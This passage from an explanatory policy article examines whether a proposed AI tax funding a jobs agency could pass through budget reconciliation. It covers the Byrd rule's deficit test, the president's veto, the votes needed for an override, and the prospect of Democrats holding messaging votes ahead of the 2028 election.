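The Byrd rule also stops reconciliation bills from increasing the deficit after the period they cover, which is usually ten years. Casar's bill could fail this test even though it includes a tax. Official estimators would count a $6 billion AI tax as only about $4.5 billion, so spending all of it would increase the deficit in their estimates. Congress could fix this by limiting the agency to three-quarters of the tax revenue or by adding another tax.

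### The president's veto

The president can still veto a reconciliation bill. Sarah Binder, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, told Stevenson that reconciliation would more likely be "a messaging tool, not a legislative tool" for Democrats. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. With 260 House seats, Democrats would need votes from 30 House Republicans, and they would also need 11 Republican senators.

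On election night, Trump posted a picture of a red hat with the word "VETO" on it. He has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, according to Claims Journal. His views on making companies share their profits are less predictable. Reason lists him among those who have called for payments to Americans funded by the AI industry. In August, Zaretsky reported that Trump had said oil companies, which were making large profits during the Iran war, "ought to give some of that back to the public". He might accept some kind of AI levy, but he would probably rather send people checks than create a New Deal-style agency designed by the chair of the Progressive Caucus.

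Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support for AI regulation to overcome the president's opposition. He also suggested that Democrats could add AI rules to the bills that Congress must pass every year. He was talking about regulation, and a new tax would be harder to add to a defense or spending bill. But if unemployment reached 8% and voters blamed AI, some Republicans might decide that opposing a jobs program was riskier than supporting a tax.

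Even without a crisis, Democrats may hold a vote they expect to lose. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Stevenson he expects them to pass some popular bills that Trump will veto, to show voters what they would do after the 2028 election. Casar's tax could be one of those bills if it polled well. If a new president signed it soon after taking office in January 2029, the first taxable sales would come in early 2030, because PRIA's summary describes a one-year delay. The five years covered by Amodei's forecast of 10–20% unemployment end that May.
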